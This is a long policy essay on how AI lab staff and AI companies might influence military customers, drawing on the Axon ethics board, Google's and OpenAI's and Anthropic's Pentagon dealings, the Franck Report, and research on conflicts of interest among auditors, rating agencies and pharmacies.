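Axon set up an AI ethics board of outside experts in 2018. A year later, Axon followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on police body cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

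Without a veto, the members could not stop Axon by voting, but they did by resigning. This worked because they were well known, had other jobs and could explain publicly why they had left. But they could resign only once. Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council, and in December 2025 the Associated Press reported that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon cameras that match faces against a watch list. Face recognition had improved since 2019, but the experts who had called it too unreliable no longer had a say in whether it was now reliable enough.

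Google's internal review stopped a weapons project without a public fight. The company had advanced in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms. On 11 February 2026, it told the government it was withdrawing. It cited a lack of "resourcing", but records Bloomberg saw show the decision followed an ethics review, The Next Web reported.

This is good evidence that people inside a company can still block something. The contest was worth far more than Google's original Maven contract, and there was no petition about it. But because Google gave an official excuse instead of saying that it had refused on principle, it set no precedent that employees could cite two months later, and other companies learned nothing about where Google draws the line.

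The review also had a clear use to assess, since a system for commanding drone swarms has an obvious military purpose. Under the classified deal, Google supplies a general model and may never learn what a unit does with it. Turner describes Google's current test as weighing benefits against harms, and argues that reviewers cannot do this if nobody tells them how the model will be used. An "any lawful use" clause can therefore bypass an ethics review even if the company keeps the review in place.

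Turner tried to design a review that management could not quietly ignore. His 25 pages of draft terms proposed a seven-member body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, that would advise on contracts and could delay them by at most ten days. Executives could overrule the body, but a yearly report to every AI employee would disclose that they had. Executives could also dissolve it, but only after giving notice and disclosing which of its findings they had not acted on.

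The design relies on publicity inside the company, so it would work only if employees were ready to react to what they read. It also depends on the chief scientist to choose the members. Still, a body that can make an override embarrassing is more realistic than one with a veto, which few companies would accept. Hassabis passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, whose subordinates looked at it, but Turner never received a decision.

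### Whether to leave or stay

Turner resigned in June and says he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal by then. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had joined DeepMind to work on electricity grids, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after Google announced the contract (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She resigned in October. Around that time, the BBC spoke to several other people who had recently quit DeepMind or were considering leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

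On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, urged everyone at the frontier labs who puts safety first to leave. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, says he long played down the dangers of his field because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, and he calls this motivated reasoning. He is mostly concerned with catastrophic risk, which bears more on the labs' development commitments than on their military contracts. But his point about motivated reasoning applies to both, because people who want to keep a job have a reason to overrate the good they do in it.

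Employees who leave a lab can still be useful. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If he is right, one more careful employee will not change a lab's incentives much, while an outside evaluator can put pressure on all the labs at once.

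The case for staying is that employees can do some things only from inside. Dean's signature on the brief worried the Pentagon because he was a senior Google executive, and people still at Google carried out the review that ended its part in the drone contest. Outside evaluators also depend on insiders, who can tell them whether a lab's published account is honest. If everyone who would object to a dangerous decision left, the lab could make the next one more easily. Hassabis made a similar case for himself, saying he wanted to be "at the table" when safety issues came up.

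Turner answers by asking what insiders have achieved. Hassabis was present for every contract, and the classified deal still gave the objectors nothing binding. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but thinks the terms were already close to the worst he could imagine. This is a fair judgement of that deal, which was probably the most important test so far. It doesn't show that insiders are useless in smaller decisions, where less money is at stake and the government isn't making threats.

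He makes a better point about pledges. If people promise never to support autonomous weapons and then stay when their company sells to a military that wants such weapons, management and customers will take their next promise less seriously. This suggests that staying is most useful for people who have told management what would make them leave and who would really go. By that standard, Bengio's advice is too broad to apply to someone with leverage and a firm limit, but it fits someone who has seen the company cross several of their limits and found a reason to stay each time.

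## Whether a supplier's presence changes the customer

Hassabis wanted to be "at the table", and the labs give much the same reason for selling to the Pentagon. A lab's presence is useful only if it sometimes changes the customer's decisions. It may have changed a few of the Pentagon's, mostly about contract wording, but no public evidence clearly shows that it changed what the military did.

### What would count as influence

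A supplier influences a customer when the customer's decision ends up closer to what the supplier wanted than it otherwise would have been. If the Pentagon was going to test a system anyway, a lab that recommended the tests had no influence. If a lab's objections provoke the Pentagon into imposing harsher terms on suppliers, the lab has changed a decision, but in the opposite direction from the one it wanted. For a lab deciding whether to stay, the relevant comparison is usually a Pentagon served by a rival, since the military will not go without AI.

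Nobody can observe what the customer would have decided without the supplier, so the evidence of influence is indirect. A concession is much stronger evidence when the customer has to give up something it values. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab has real influence, and the customer then grants one of the lab's requests. If the concession is minor, and the customer would make it 80% of the time for an influential lab and 60% of the time for any other, the observer's estimate should rise only to about 36%. If the concession is major, and the customer would make it 50% of the time for an influential lab and 5% of the time for any other, the estimate should rise to about 81%.

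### The Pentagon's AI principles

In February 2020, Defence Secretary Mark Esper adopted five principles calling for military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They came from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of civilian advisers led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The board had consulted experts from government, universities and companies for over a year. The Pentagon's final list was "just about identical" to the board's, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Defense Department Officially Adopts AI Ethics Principles*.

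Technology executives therefore helped write a policy that the military adopted almost unchanged. But they were advisers, not suppliers negotiating over a product. The Pentagon also had its own reasons to want the policy. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Adopts New Ethical Principles For Artificial Intelligence* reported that officials hoped it would strengthen work with non-traditional partners. Google had left Project Maven less than two years earlier, so its departure may have done as much to produce the principles as the advice of people who stayed.

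The principles were also an easy concession. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told Fortune (2020) that she worried they were "a bit of an ethics-washing project", because the word "appropriate" is open to many interpretations. But they did lead to some practical work. *Responsible AI*, from the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), describes the policies, tools and training the office built to carry them out, and the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires AI in weapon systems to be consistent with the principles.

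Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention the principles (Defense One, *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, 2026). The Pentagon also merged the Defense Innovation Board into a new body, and in 2025 it roughly halved the office that oversees the armed services' testing. A former senior official told Defense One that policy statements are "window dressing" as long as testing standards stay high, and that the services do the initial testing themselves. If he is right, it made little difference that the board got the principles adopted or that the Pentagon later dropped them from its strategy.

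### What the labs have won since 2025

The agreements of July 2025 gave all four labs a formal way to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, and Google was also to lead seminars on responsible deployment, according to The Intercept. Six months later, in its new strategy, the Pentagon demanded an end to suppliers' own limits, the opposite of what Anthropic wanted. Under the contracts, the purpose of the labs' feedback was to deliver AI that meets "the warfighter's needs", so a lab that argued for restrictions was giving advice the Pentagon had not asked for. The labs may have improved other parts of the strategy, but their advice is not public.

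Anthropic's two bans seem to be weak evidence that a supplier changes its customer, because the Pentagon appears to have given up nothing at first by accepting them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) found that the company's government usage policy had ruled out both uses since the Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. The Pentagon appeared to have no objection until the dispute. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the bans had not delayed the military's adoption of its models. No public evidence shows that an officer planned a forbidden use and dropped it because of the contract. By February 2026, when the Pentagon reportedly did want to analyse bulk data on Americans, it chose to replace Anthropic.

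Anthropic also knew little about how the military was using Claude. The Intercept reported that Amodei told Bloomberg News he did not know whether Claude had been involved in an American airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran.

The dispute changed government policy, but against Anthropic's wishes. According to an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, the June 2026 presidential memorandum's rule against disabling AI systems "cannot be read apart from" the standoff. The company's refusal may also have encouraged senators to write limits on autonomous weapons into the defence bill. If so, Anthropic influenced policy in the direction it wanted, but by refusing in public rather than by remaining a supplier.

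When OpenAI signed its classified deal with the Pentagon, it asked the government to try to settle with Anthropic and to offer OpenAI's terms to every lab. It also told officials that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk (OpenAI). Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March, four days after the deal. Emil Michael kept negotiating with Anthropic until 4 March, but he had been doing so since December, so the continued talks are little evidence that OpenAI's request to settle mattered.

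The effect of OpenAI's request for common terms is harder to judge. Jeremy Lewin, a senior official responsible for foreign assistance, said that OpenAI and xAI had accepted the compromise that Anthropic rejected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. If so, the Pentagon was already offering similar terms to several labs before OpenAI asked. But later contracts seem to differ. The Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies in May, including Google. Google reportedly has to adjust its safety filters on request, while OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its filters.

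OpenAI's contract also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified agreements. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that the department had provided "virtually no details" of the eight deals. Google may have turned down OpenAI's terms, or the Pentagon may never have offered them.

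The clause on "minimal refusal rates" is the most promising evidence that OpenAI influenced the Pentagon. If the Pentagon dropped it because OpenAI objected, as the company says, that would meet the test. But Biddle also obtained a document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicating that OpenAI agreed that day to the version of the contract containing the clause. OpenAI's account could still be true if the parties changed the text but kept the version number. Even then, OpenAI would have influenced what it had to supply, as it did with its March amendment on surveillance. Neither change shows that the military used AI differently as a result.

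### The promised working group

When OpenAI announced that amendment, it also said the Pentagon planned a working group to bring together leaders from frontier labs and cloud providers with the department's policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected the group to be "an important forum" for discussing new AI capabilities, privacy and national security.

Nine months later, there is no public sign that the group has met. Neither side appears to have announced its members, an agenda or any recommendations. OpenAI's statement and principles of July 2026 describe at length how the company hopes to educate agencies, but do not mention the group.

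The group may have met in private. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described the White House and AI companies working on secret safety measures in August, so officials and labs do sometimes cooperate out of public view. But OpenAI cited the group as one of the benefits of its deal when defending it, and outsiders have no evidence that OpenAI has received that benefit.

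### How insiders lose influence

In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes in the American South. He used "co-optation" to mean absorbing outsiders into an organisation's leadership or policymaking to head off a threat. An organisation that needs the support of a group it does not control gives members of that group seats or tasks, and they come to share responsibility for what the organisation does. Whether they also share control depends on how much power they have outside the organisation.

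The Authority drew ordinary farmers into local associations that helped run its programmes but decided little. But the agricultural colleges and the main farm lobby had allies in Congress, so they gained real control over its farm policy and steered it towards better-off farmers. Selznick's study is therefore also evidence that insiders can change an organisation if they have their own power base. The Defense Innovation Board had prestige but no such base, and the Pentagon could merge it into another body. The labs have more power than the Board because they own something the Pentagon wants.

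A customer can also co-opt its supplier. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the defence secretary (Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). She presumably knows how to persuade Pentagon officials, but she may also share many of their assumptions.

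James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked in the State Department and the White House until 1966, explained why officials who doubted the Vietnam War rarely said so. In his 1968 essay *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, he called the problem the "effectiveness trap". An official disagrees with a policy but believes he can do more good by staying. He expects that objecting now would use up goodwill he will need for a more important issue, so he keeps quiet, and the same reasoning applies when the next issue comes.

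The trap is hard to escape because staying silent can look like the better choice every time. Suppose an objection has a 10% chance of changing a decision and a 30% chance of ending the official's access. If he expects five more chances to object, each with the same odds of success, his access is worth half a changed decision. Objecting now would gain him 0.1 of a decision on average and lose him 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15, so he stays silent. But if he always expects five more chances, he never objects, and his access never changes a decision.

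Thomson also described how the government tamed people who did speak up. George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam. His colleagues asked for his objections from time to time and felt they had heard the other side fairly, but the escalation continued. A lab that the Pentagon regularly consults about safety could end up in the same position. But Anthropic objected in February 2026 even though it expected to lose its access, so not every lab falls into the trap.

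The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave ("exit") or try to change it from within ("voice"). Managers have a reason to listen to a complaint if they believe that the person will otherwise leave and that this would hurt the organisation. If they don't believe this, they can ignore the complaint with little consequence. Hirschman drew on Thomson's essay to argue that official dissenters like Ball had given up their strongest weapon, the threat to resign in protest.

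For exit to matter, the organisation must also feel the loss. Hirschman became interested in the subject through Nigeria's railways, which kept performing badly even as customers switched to lorries. The state covered the losses, and the customers most likely to complain had already gone. The Pentagon is now also protecting itself against exit, by buying from several labs at once. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the June memorandum calls for bringing in rival suppliers quickly so that none becomes a choke point. This weakens the voice of every lab, including those that never considered leaving. Under OpenAI's principles, "sustained or systemic misalignment" may lead it to end a partnership, but the Pentagon has little reason to fear such a vague threat from a supplier it can replace.

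### The Franck Report

The physicist James Franck joined the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project in 1942 on the condition that, if the United States came close to having an atomic bomb before any other country, he could tell a senior policymaker how he thought it should be used. On 11 June 1945, Franck and six colleagues signed a report that argued against a surprise attack on Japan and proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island. They warned that with a surprise attack the United States would lose the trust of other nations and start an arms race.

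Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, took the report to Washington the next day and left it with an aide to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. In a covering note, Compton objected that it overlooked the lives that a quick end to the war might save. By then, the committee advising Stimson had already recommended, on 1 June, using the bomb against Japan without warning. Four senior scientists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, then told the committee that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and the committee stood by its recommendation. Stimson may never have read Franck's report. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

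Franck had negotiated a right to be heard, but he had nothing to bargain with. His laboratory had finished most of its work, so a mass resignation in Chicago would hardly have delayed the bomb, and secrecy laws kept the scientists from appealing to the public. Officials could also choose between experts, much as Hegseth could tell Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. Joseph Rotblat quit the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, but the work continued after he left.

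The scientists had more success after the war. They campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a large role in controlling atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission. This decision was easier to influence because Congress was still divided and the scientists could now lobby it in public.

### What can be learned without seeing the alternative

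Nobody knows what Truman would have done if Franck's report had arrived in April, or how the Vietnam War would have gone if more officials had resigned. The cases still show that access alone doesn't guarantee influence, as Franck's experience illustrates, and that insiders can change an institution, as the farm lobby did with the Tennessee Valley Authority.

A lab cannot learn how often insiders succeed from cases like Vietnam and Hiroshima. Historians study these cases because of what happened there, while an adviser who talks a minister out of a bad plan may leave no trace. This makes insiders look less effective than they are. But insiders also like to take credit for preventing disasters, and their claims are just as hard to check.

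We can't observe how a customer would have acted without a particular supplier, but comparing suppliers can partly make up for that. OpenAI and xAI reached classified agreements with the same Pentagon officials within days of each other. OpenAI's contract now restricts deliberate surveillance of Americans, while xAI has no publicly known restriction. OpenAI's bargaining probably explains some of that difference, but protests from its staff and customers may also have contributed.

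The comparison covers only the contracts' terms. Showing that a lab had changed the military's conduct would require evidence such as a record of a commander dropping a planned use after an OpenAI engineer objected. Such a record would probably be classified.

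## How being paid by a party changes judgement of it

Before a lab can object to a military use, it has to decide that the use is unacceptable, which means judging a customer that pays it. Pollution auditors, accountants and credit-rating agencies have long been in a similar position. Most research on them finds that payment biases their judgement in the payer's favour, though some auditors seem to be stricter with their most important clients.

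### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required such plants to submit a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports, but plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

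The researchers moved about half the plants, chosen at random, to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

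Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

The new system cut this false reporting by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement came from the system itself and not from it attracting more honest firms.

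About six months after the last audits, the plants' average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the comparison plants. A few extremely dirty comparison plants explain part of this difference, which falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped. The accurate reports led to cuts almost entirely at the worst polluters, where the regulator was most likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

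Because the plants got the whole package, the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this incentive mattered. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. For example, re-checks alone would do little if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired.

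### Bias that people do not notice in themselves

A lab's staff might misjudge a customer sincerely, whereas an auditor who invents a pollution reading knows it is false, and the officials who kept quiet about Vietnam knew they disagreed with the war. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that conflicts of interest often compromise professionals more than they realise, a process they call "moral seduction".

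Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested the idea on 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%. The gap is modest, but the clients were imaginary, no fee depended on the answers, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

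A second experiment recruited 112 people through newspapers and on two Pittsburgh campuses. They worked in groups of four, as the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. After advising their side, the advisers privately estimated the company's value, earning an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Although all the advisers had read the same documents, the sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

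The advisers suspected some bias but badly underestimated it. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In a third experiment, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were.

Advisers' private estimates did not differ detectably whether they were paid a flat fee, a share of the outcome or a chance of future business. Moore and colleagues infer that representing one side biases people more than money does. The experiment is too small to establish this, with only 56 advisers across three pay schemes and a few dollars at stake. The third experiment does show that a flat fee is not enough to make people impartial, because every adviser in it received one and their estimates still differed by side, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

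Moore and colleagues also doubt that legal penalties help much, since people cannot correct a bias they don't see. But in Gujarat, re-checks and better incentives removed most of the false reporting. This may be because a second team can measure the dust in a chimney, whereas people can easily misjudge the value of a young company in good faith. Deciding whether a series of requests to a model amounts to "surveillance" is more like valuing the company than measuring dust.

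### Bond ratings after issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in bond quality cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

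Jiang and colleagues found an average rise of about a fifth of a rating category. This lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, saving it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring higher fees or had lower credit quality. If labs behave similarly, they will judge most uses fairly but be lenient in the few cases that matter most to the customer, and an average over all their decisions would hide that leniency.

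A higher rating may still be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults than agencies paid by investors, possibly because companies share more information with an agency they pay. Labs similarly argue for working closely with the military on the grounds that a supplier can better judge a customer it knows well.

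Evidence on long relationships between companies and rating agencies is less encouraging. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that companies that had been with an agency longer had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. Investors seemed to notice, because they paid less for those companies' bonds.

Having investors pay for credit ratings does not remove the problem either, because it can replace one bias with another. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want those bonds but must hold more capital against them if the rating is low, so they benefit from upgrades.

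### Auditors who were stricter with important clients

In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) found the opposite pattern among American accountants. They studied 6,747 companies audited by 499 local offices of the five largest accounting firms. Measured by clients' sales, no client made up more than 0.2% of a whole firm's business, but the average client made up about 8% of its local office's. If fees make accountants lenient, offices should be most lenient with the clients they depend on most.

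Among 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, auditors were somewhat more likely to warn publicly that a client might not survive the year if the client was important to them, though this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). In a broader sample of 4,952 companies, important clients also had smaller discretionary accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can use to move profits up or down. This effect was statistically clear but small. A client whose share of the office was ten percentage points larger had discretionary accruals lower by about 0.4% of its assets, compared with an average of 8.7%.

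Reynolds and Francis attribute the caution to reputation and legal liability, because a bad audit of a large client does more damage. They calculate that if General Motors' market value fell by 10%, a lawsuit over the loss could be for more than the annual worldwide revenue of any of the five firms.

The researchers had no data on fees, so they measured each client's importance using the logarithm of its sales, under which a company with $1 billion in sales counts only 1.5 times as much as one with $10 million. A client's measured importance therefore depended heavily on how few other clients its office had, and the results may partly show that smaller offices were stricter. However, the results held when the researchers left out the very smallest and largest offices.

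*Reexamining the influence of large clients on office-level auditor reporting decisions* (Lim, 2016) repeated the analysis with newer data and actual fees. This time, auditors allowed higher-paying clients larger discretionary accruals, and were neither more nor less likely to warn that those clients might not survive. Lim's fee data are a good reason to prefer this result, although auditors may also have changed between the two periods. Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, had sent the earlier paper to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to dispute part of the SEC's case for banning auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit.

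Chinese data support the idea that liability matters. *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China* (Chen, Wu and Sun, 2011) found that from 1995 to 2000 individual auditors were less likely to issue critical opinions on their more important clients. From 2001 to 2004, after legal changes that favoured investors, they were more likely to issue critical opinions on those clients. Other things also changed in China over those years, but the reversal is what Reynolds and Francis's explanation predicts.

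However, Chen, Li and Chi, in *Client importance and audit quality*, studied the unpublished corrections that Chinese auditors made to clients' accounts and found lower audit quality for important clients. Lim also found that auditors were lenient about accruals but not in published warnings. Auditors may be careful with judgements that a court or newspaper could later hold against them and more lenient elsewhere. Only a few studies support this, which is weak evidence, but if it is true, it would be a problem for classified work, where almost every judgement is secret.

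### When leniency pays

A simple calculation accounts for much of the disagreement between these studies. Let F be what a customer is worth to whoever judges it, and s the chance that an honest adverse verdict loses that customer. Let d be the chance that a lenient verdict comes to light, and H what the judge then loses. Leniency pays when

sF > dH

Suppose an audit office has a client worth $1 million and a 30% chance of losing it by being honest. Honesty then costs $300,000 on average. If leniency has a 2% chance of leading to a $50 million loss, it costs $1 million on average, so the office should be strict. Now suppose a lab has a $200 million contract and a 50% chance of losing it if it accuses the customer of a breach. Honesty then costs $100 million on average. If overlooking the breach has a 1% chance of becoming public and would then cost the lab $500 million, leniency costs $5 million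 on average. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 20% for honesty to cost less than leniency.

In Gujarat, random assignment and central payment brought s close to zero, and re-checks raised d. When S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers, issuers gained control over its fees. The legal changes in China probably raised H. The formula does not cover sincere bias, because someone who sees no breach never makes the calculation. Correcting sincere bias requires a second judge who doesn't work for the same side.

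### Sellers who must judge their buyers

An auditor's client pays for an impartial judgement, but the Pentagon pays OpenAI for a model. OpenAI says it can also check the Pentagon's compliance. American pharmacies are more like OpenAI than auditors are, because they sell a product and must also judge who should have it. *Anatomy of Opioid Diversion* (2025) explains that pharmacies must check that prescriptions are valid and report suspicious purchases to the federal drug agency.

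Janssen and Zhang (2023), in *Retail Pharmacies and Drug Diversion during the Opioid Epidemic*, found that independent pharmacies dispensed 39.1% more opioids than chain pharmacies and 60.5% more OxyContin, a widely abused painkiller. When a chain took over an independent pharmacy, the pharmacy's opioid sales fell. To test whether independents just served more patients in pain, they looked at what happened after OxyContin was reformulated, which reduced demand from people misusing it but not from patients. They concluded that misuse accounted for at least a third of the OxyContin gap.

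Janssen and Zhang report that differences in competition and in whether the pharmacist owned the shop drove the results. An owner keeps the profit from a doubtful sale, while a chain's employee mostly doesn't. Sellers' judgement of buyers therefore seems to be biased too, but less so when the person judging the buyer doesn't profit directly from the sale.

Stricter laws reduced these sales, but some moved to neighboring states. *Supply-Side Opioid Restrictions and the Retail Pharmacy Market* examines state laws against "pill mills", clinics that overprescribe opioids. Pharmacies in states with these laws lost sales, especially standalone shops in competitive areas, while pharmacies just across the border in states without them gained sales.

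### How far this applies to an AI lab

A lab has a reason to be strict that the Gujarat auditors lacked, because it wrote the limit itself and some of its staff and customers chose the lab partly for that limit. But if it has told the public that its safeguards work, it also has a reason not to find a breach, since finding one would show that it was wrong.

Legal liability is the best explanation for why auditors are strict, but it is a much weaker constraint on a lab. Investors can read a company's accounts and sue its auditor after a collapse, but people under secret surveillance will rarely learn that a model was involved. The government can also punish a lab that accuses it, which few audit clients can do to their auditors.

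Even when a contract is a small part of a lab's revenue, as the Pentagon agreement was for Anthropic, the people making decisions about the customer may have reason to be lenient. Reynolds and Francis's distinction between firms and offices suggests looking at those people's incentives. A team that exists to serve the military could lose its budget if the contract ended. A lab can reduce this problem by giving the decision to staff whose pay and promotion do not depend on the account.

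It could go further and copy Gujarat's approach. An outside body would assign security-cleared reviewers at random, pay them from a central fund and have a second team re-check a fifth of their decisions. In the earlier example of a monitoring system that raises about 1,000 alarms a day, re-checking 200 decisions at five minutes each would take about 17 hours a day, or roughly two more full-time reviewers. Their pay would be a small expense for a large contract, but re-checking would not catch misuse that never raised an alarm.

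Finding a suitable payer would be harder than in Gujarat, where the regulator wanted accurate reports and was separate from the polluters. The Pentagon would be the party under review, and it controls access to the classified records. A body that answers to Congress would be more independent but would have political interests of its own. Re-checks would also work less well than in Gujarat if two honest reviewers could disagree about what counts as surveillance. The lab and the customer could narrow that disagreement by agreeing on worked examples before a disputed request arrives, when neither side knows which answer it will want.

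## Engagement with exit conditions set in advance

A lab can decide in advance on an exit condition, a test whose failure would oblige it to stop serving a customer. American companies in apartheid South Africa and Google in China tried partial versions of this. Polaroid left South Africa only after a document leaked, and Google left China only after a cyberattack.

### Why a supplier can always find a reason to stay

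Suppose leaving a customer would cost a lab $100 million, and the lab puts the harm from each breach of contract at $20 million. If it weighs each breach separately, it stays every time. After ten breaches the harm comes to $200 million, twice what leaving would have cost. Leaving is worthwhile only if the lab expects more than five further breaches, and a lab that has just received an apology will rarely expect that many.

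If a lab sets an exit rule in advance, such as leaving after the second breach, it has to estimate the combined effect of repeated breaches before the customer has apologized for one or the lab has a team it would need to disband. The rule can also change how the customer behaves. Suppose breaking a term is worth $10 million to the customer, and replacing the lab would cost it $50 million. The customer expects to gain from the breach if it thinks the chance that the lab will leave is below 20%. After the lab has forgiven four breaches, the customer will probably think the chance is much lower than that. If the customer believes the rule, the lab may never have to use it.

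The customer will believe the exit rule only if it has a standard that two people would apply in the same way, and someone outside the lab applies it. The rule needs a date, because otherwise the lab can always wait a little longer. The lab must also lose something if it ignores the result, or it can rewrite the rule when the time comes, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Each of the historical cases lacked at least one of these parts.

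| Part | Polaroid's ban on government sales, 1971 | Leon Sullivan's deadline, 1985 | Google's promise to reconsider, 2006 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Clear | Clear | Vague |
| Assessor | None, until a leak | Sullivan | Google |
| Date | None | 31 May 1987 | None |
| Cost of ignoring it | Bad publicity and a boycott | Loss of Sullivan's support | Bad publicity |

### Polaroid in South Africa

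In 1970 two African American employees of Polaroid, Ken Williams and Caroline Hunter, discovered that South Africa's government was using the company's products to make photographs for passbooks. Black South Africans had to carry these, and the state used them to control where they lived and worked. Williams and Hunter formed the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement, which demanded that the company leave South Africa, state its position on apartheid and give its South African profits to liberation movements. More than 200 people, mostly employees, joined a protest that October. Two weeks later Polaroid said it would stop sales that might serve apartheid, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Stops Selling Its Film Products To South Africa* (1970).

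The protesters were right about the film, but their claims about Polaroid's ID-2 machine, which produced identity cards, are unproven. Jelonnek (2019), in *Polaroid in Südafrika*, found no passbook that matched the machine's format. Polaroid employees who defended the company wrote in 1971 that its inquiries had found that about 10% of passbook photographs used Polaroid film. They also wrote that 13 of the 65 machines sold in South Africa had gone to the military.

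Polaroid's founder, Edwin Land, asked a group of employees to study the case and promised to carry out their decision "whatever it is" (Time's *Polaroid's Big Gamble on Small Cameras*). Half of the group's 14 members were Black, but none belonged to the protest movement. The group chose to stay in South Africa, and in January 1971 Polaroid announced a one-year "experiment". It would sell nothing to the government, including the army and police. Its independent distributor, Frank & Hirsch, would raise Black employees' pay and train them for better jobs, and Polaroid would pay for 500 scholarships. South Africa brought in about $1.5 million a year, less than 0.5% of the company's business (The Harvard Crimson's *Polaroid Announces 'Experiment' To Help Blacks in South Africa*).

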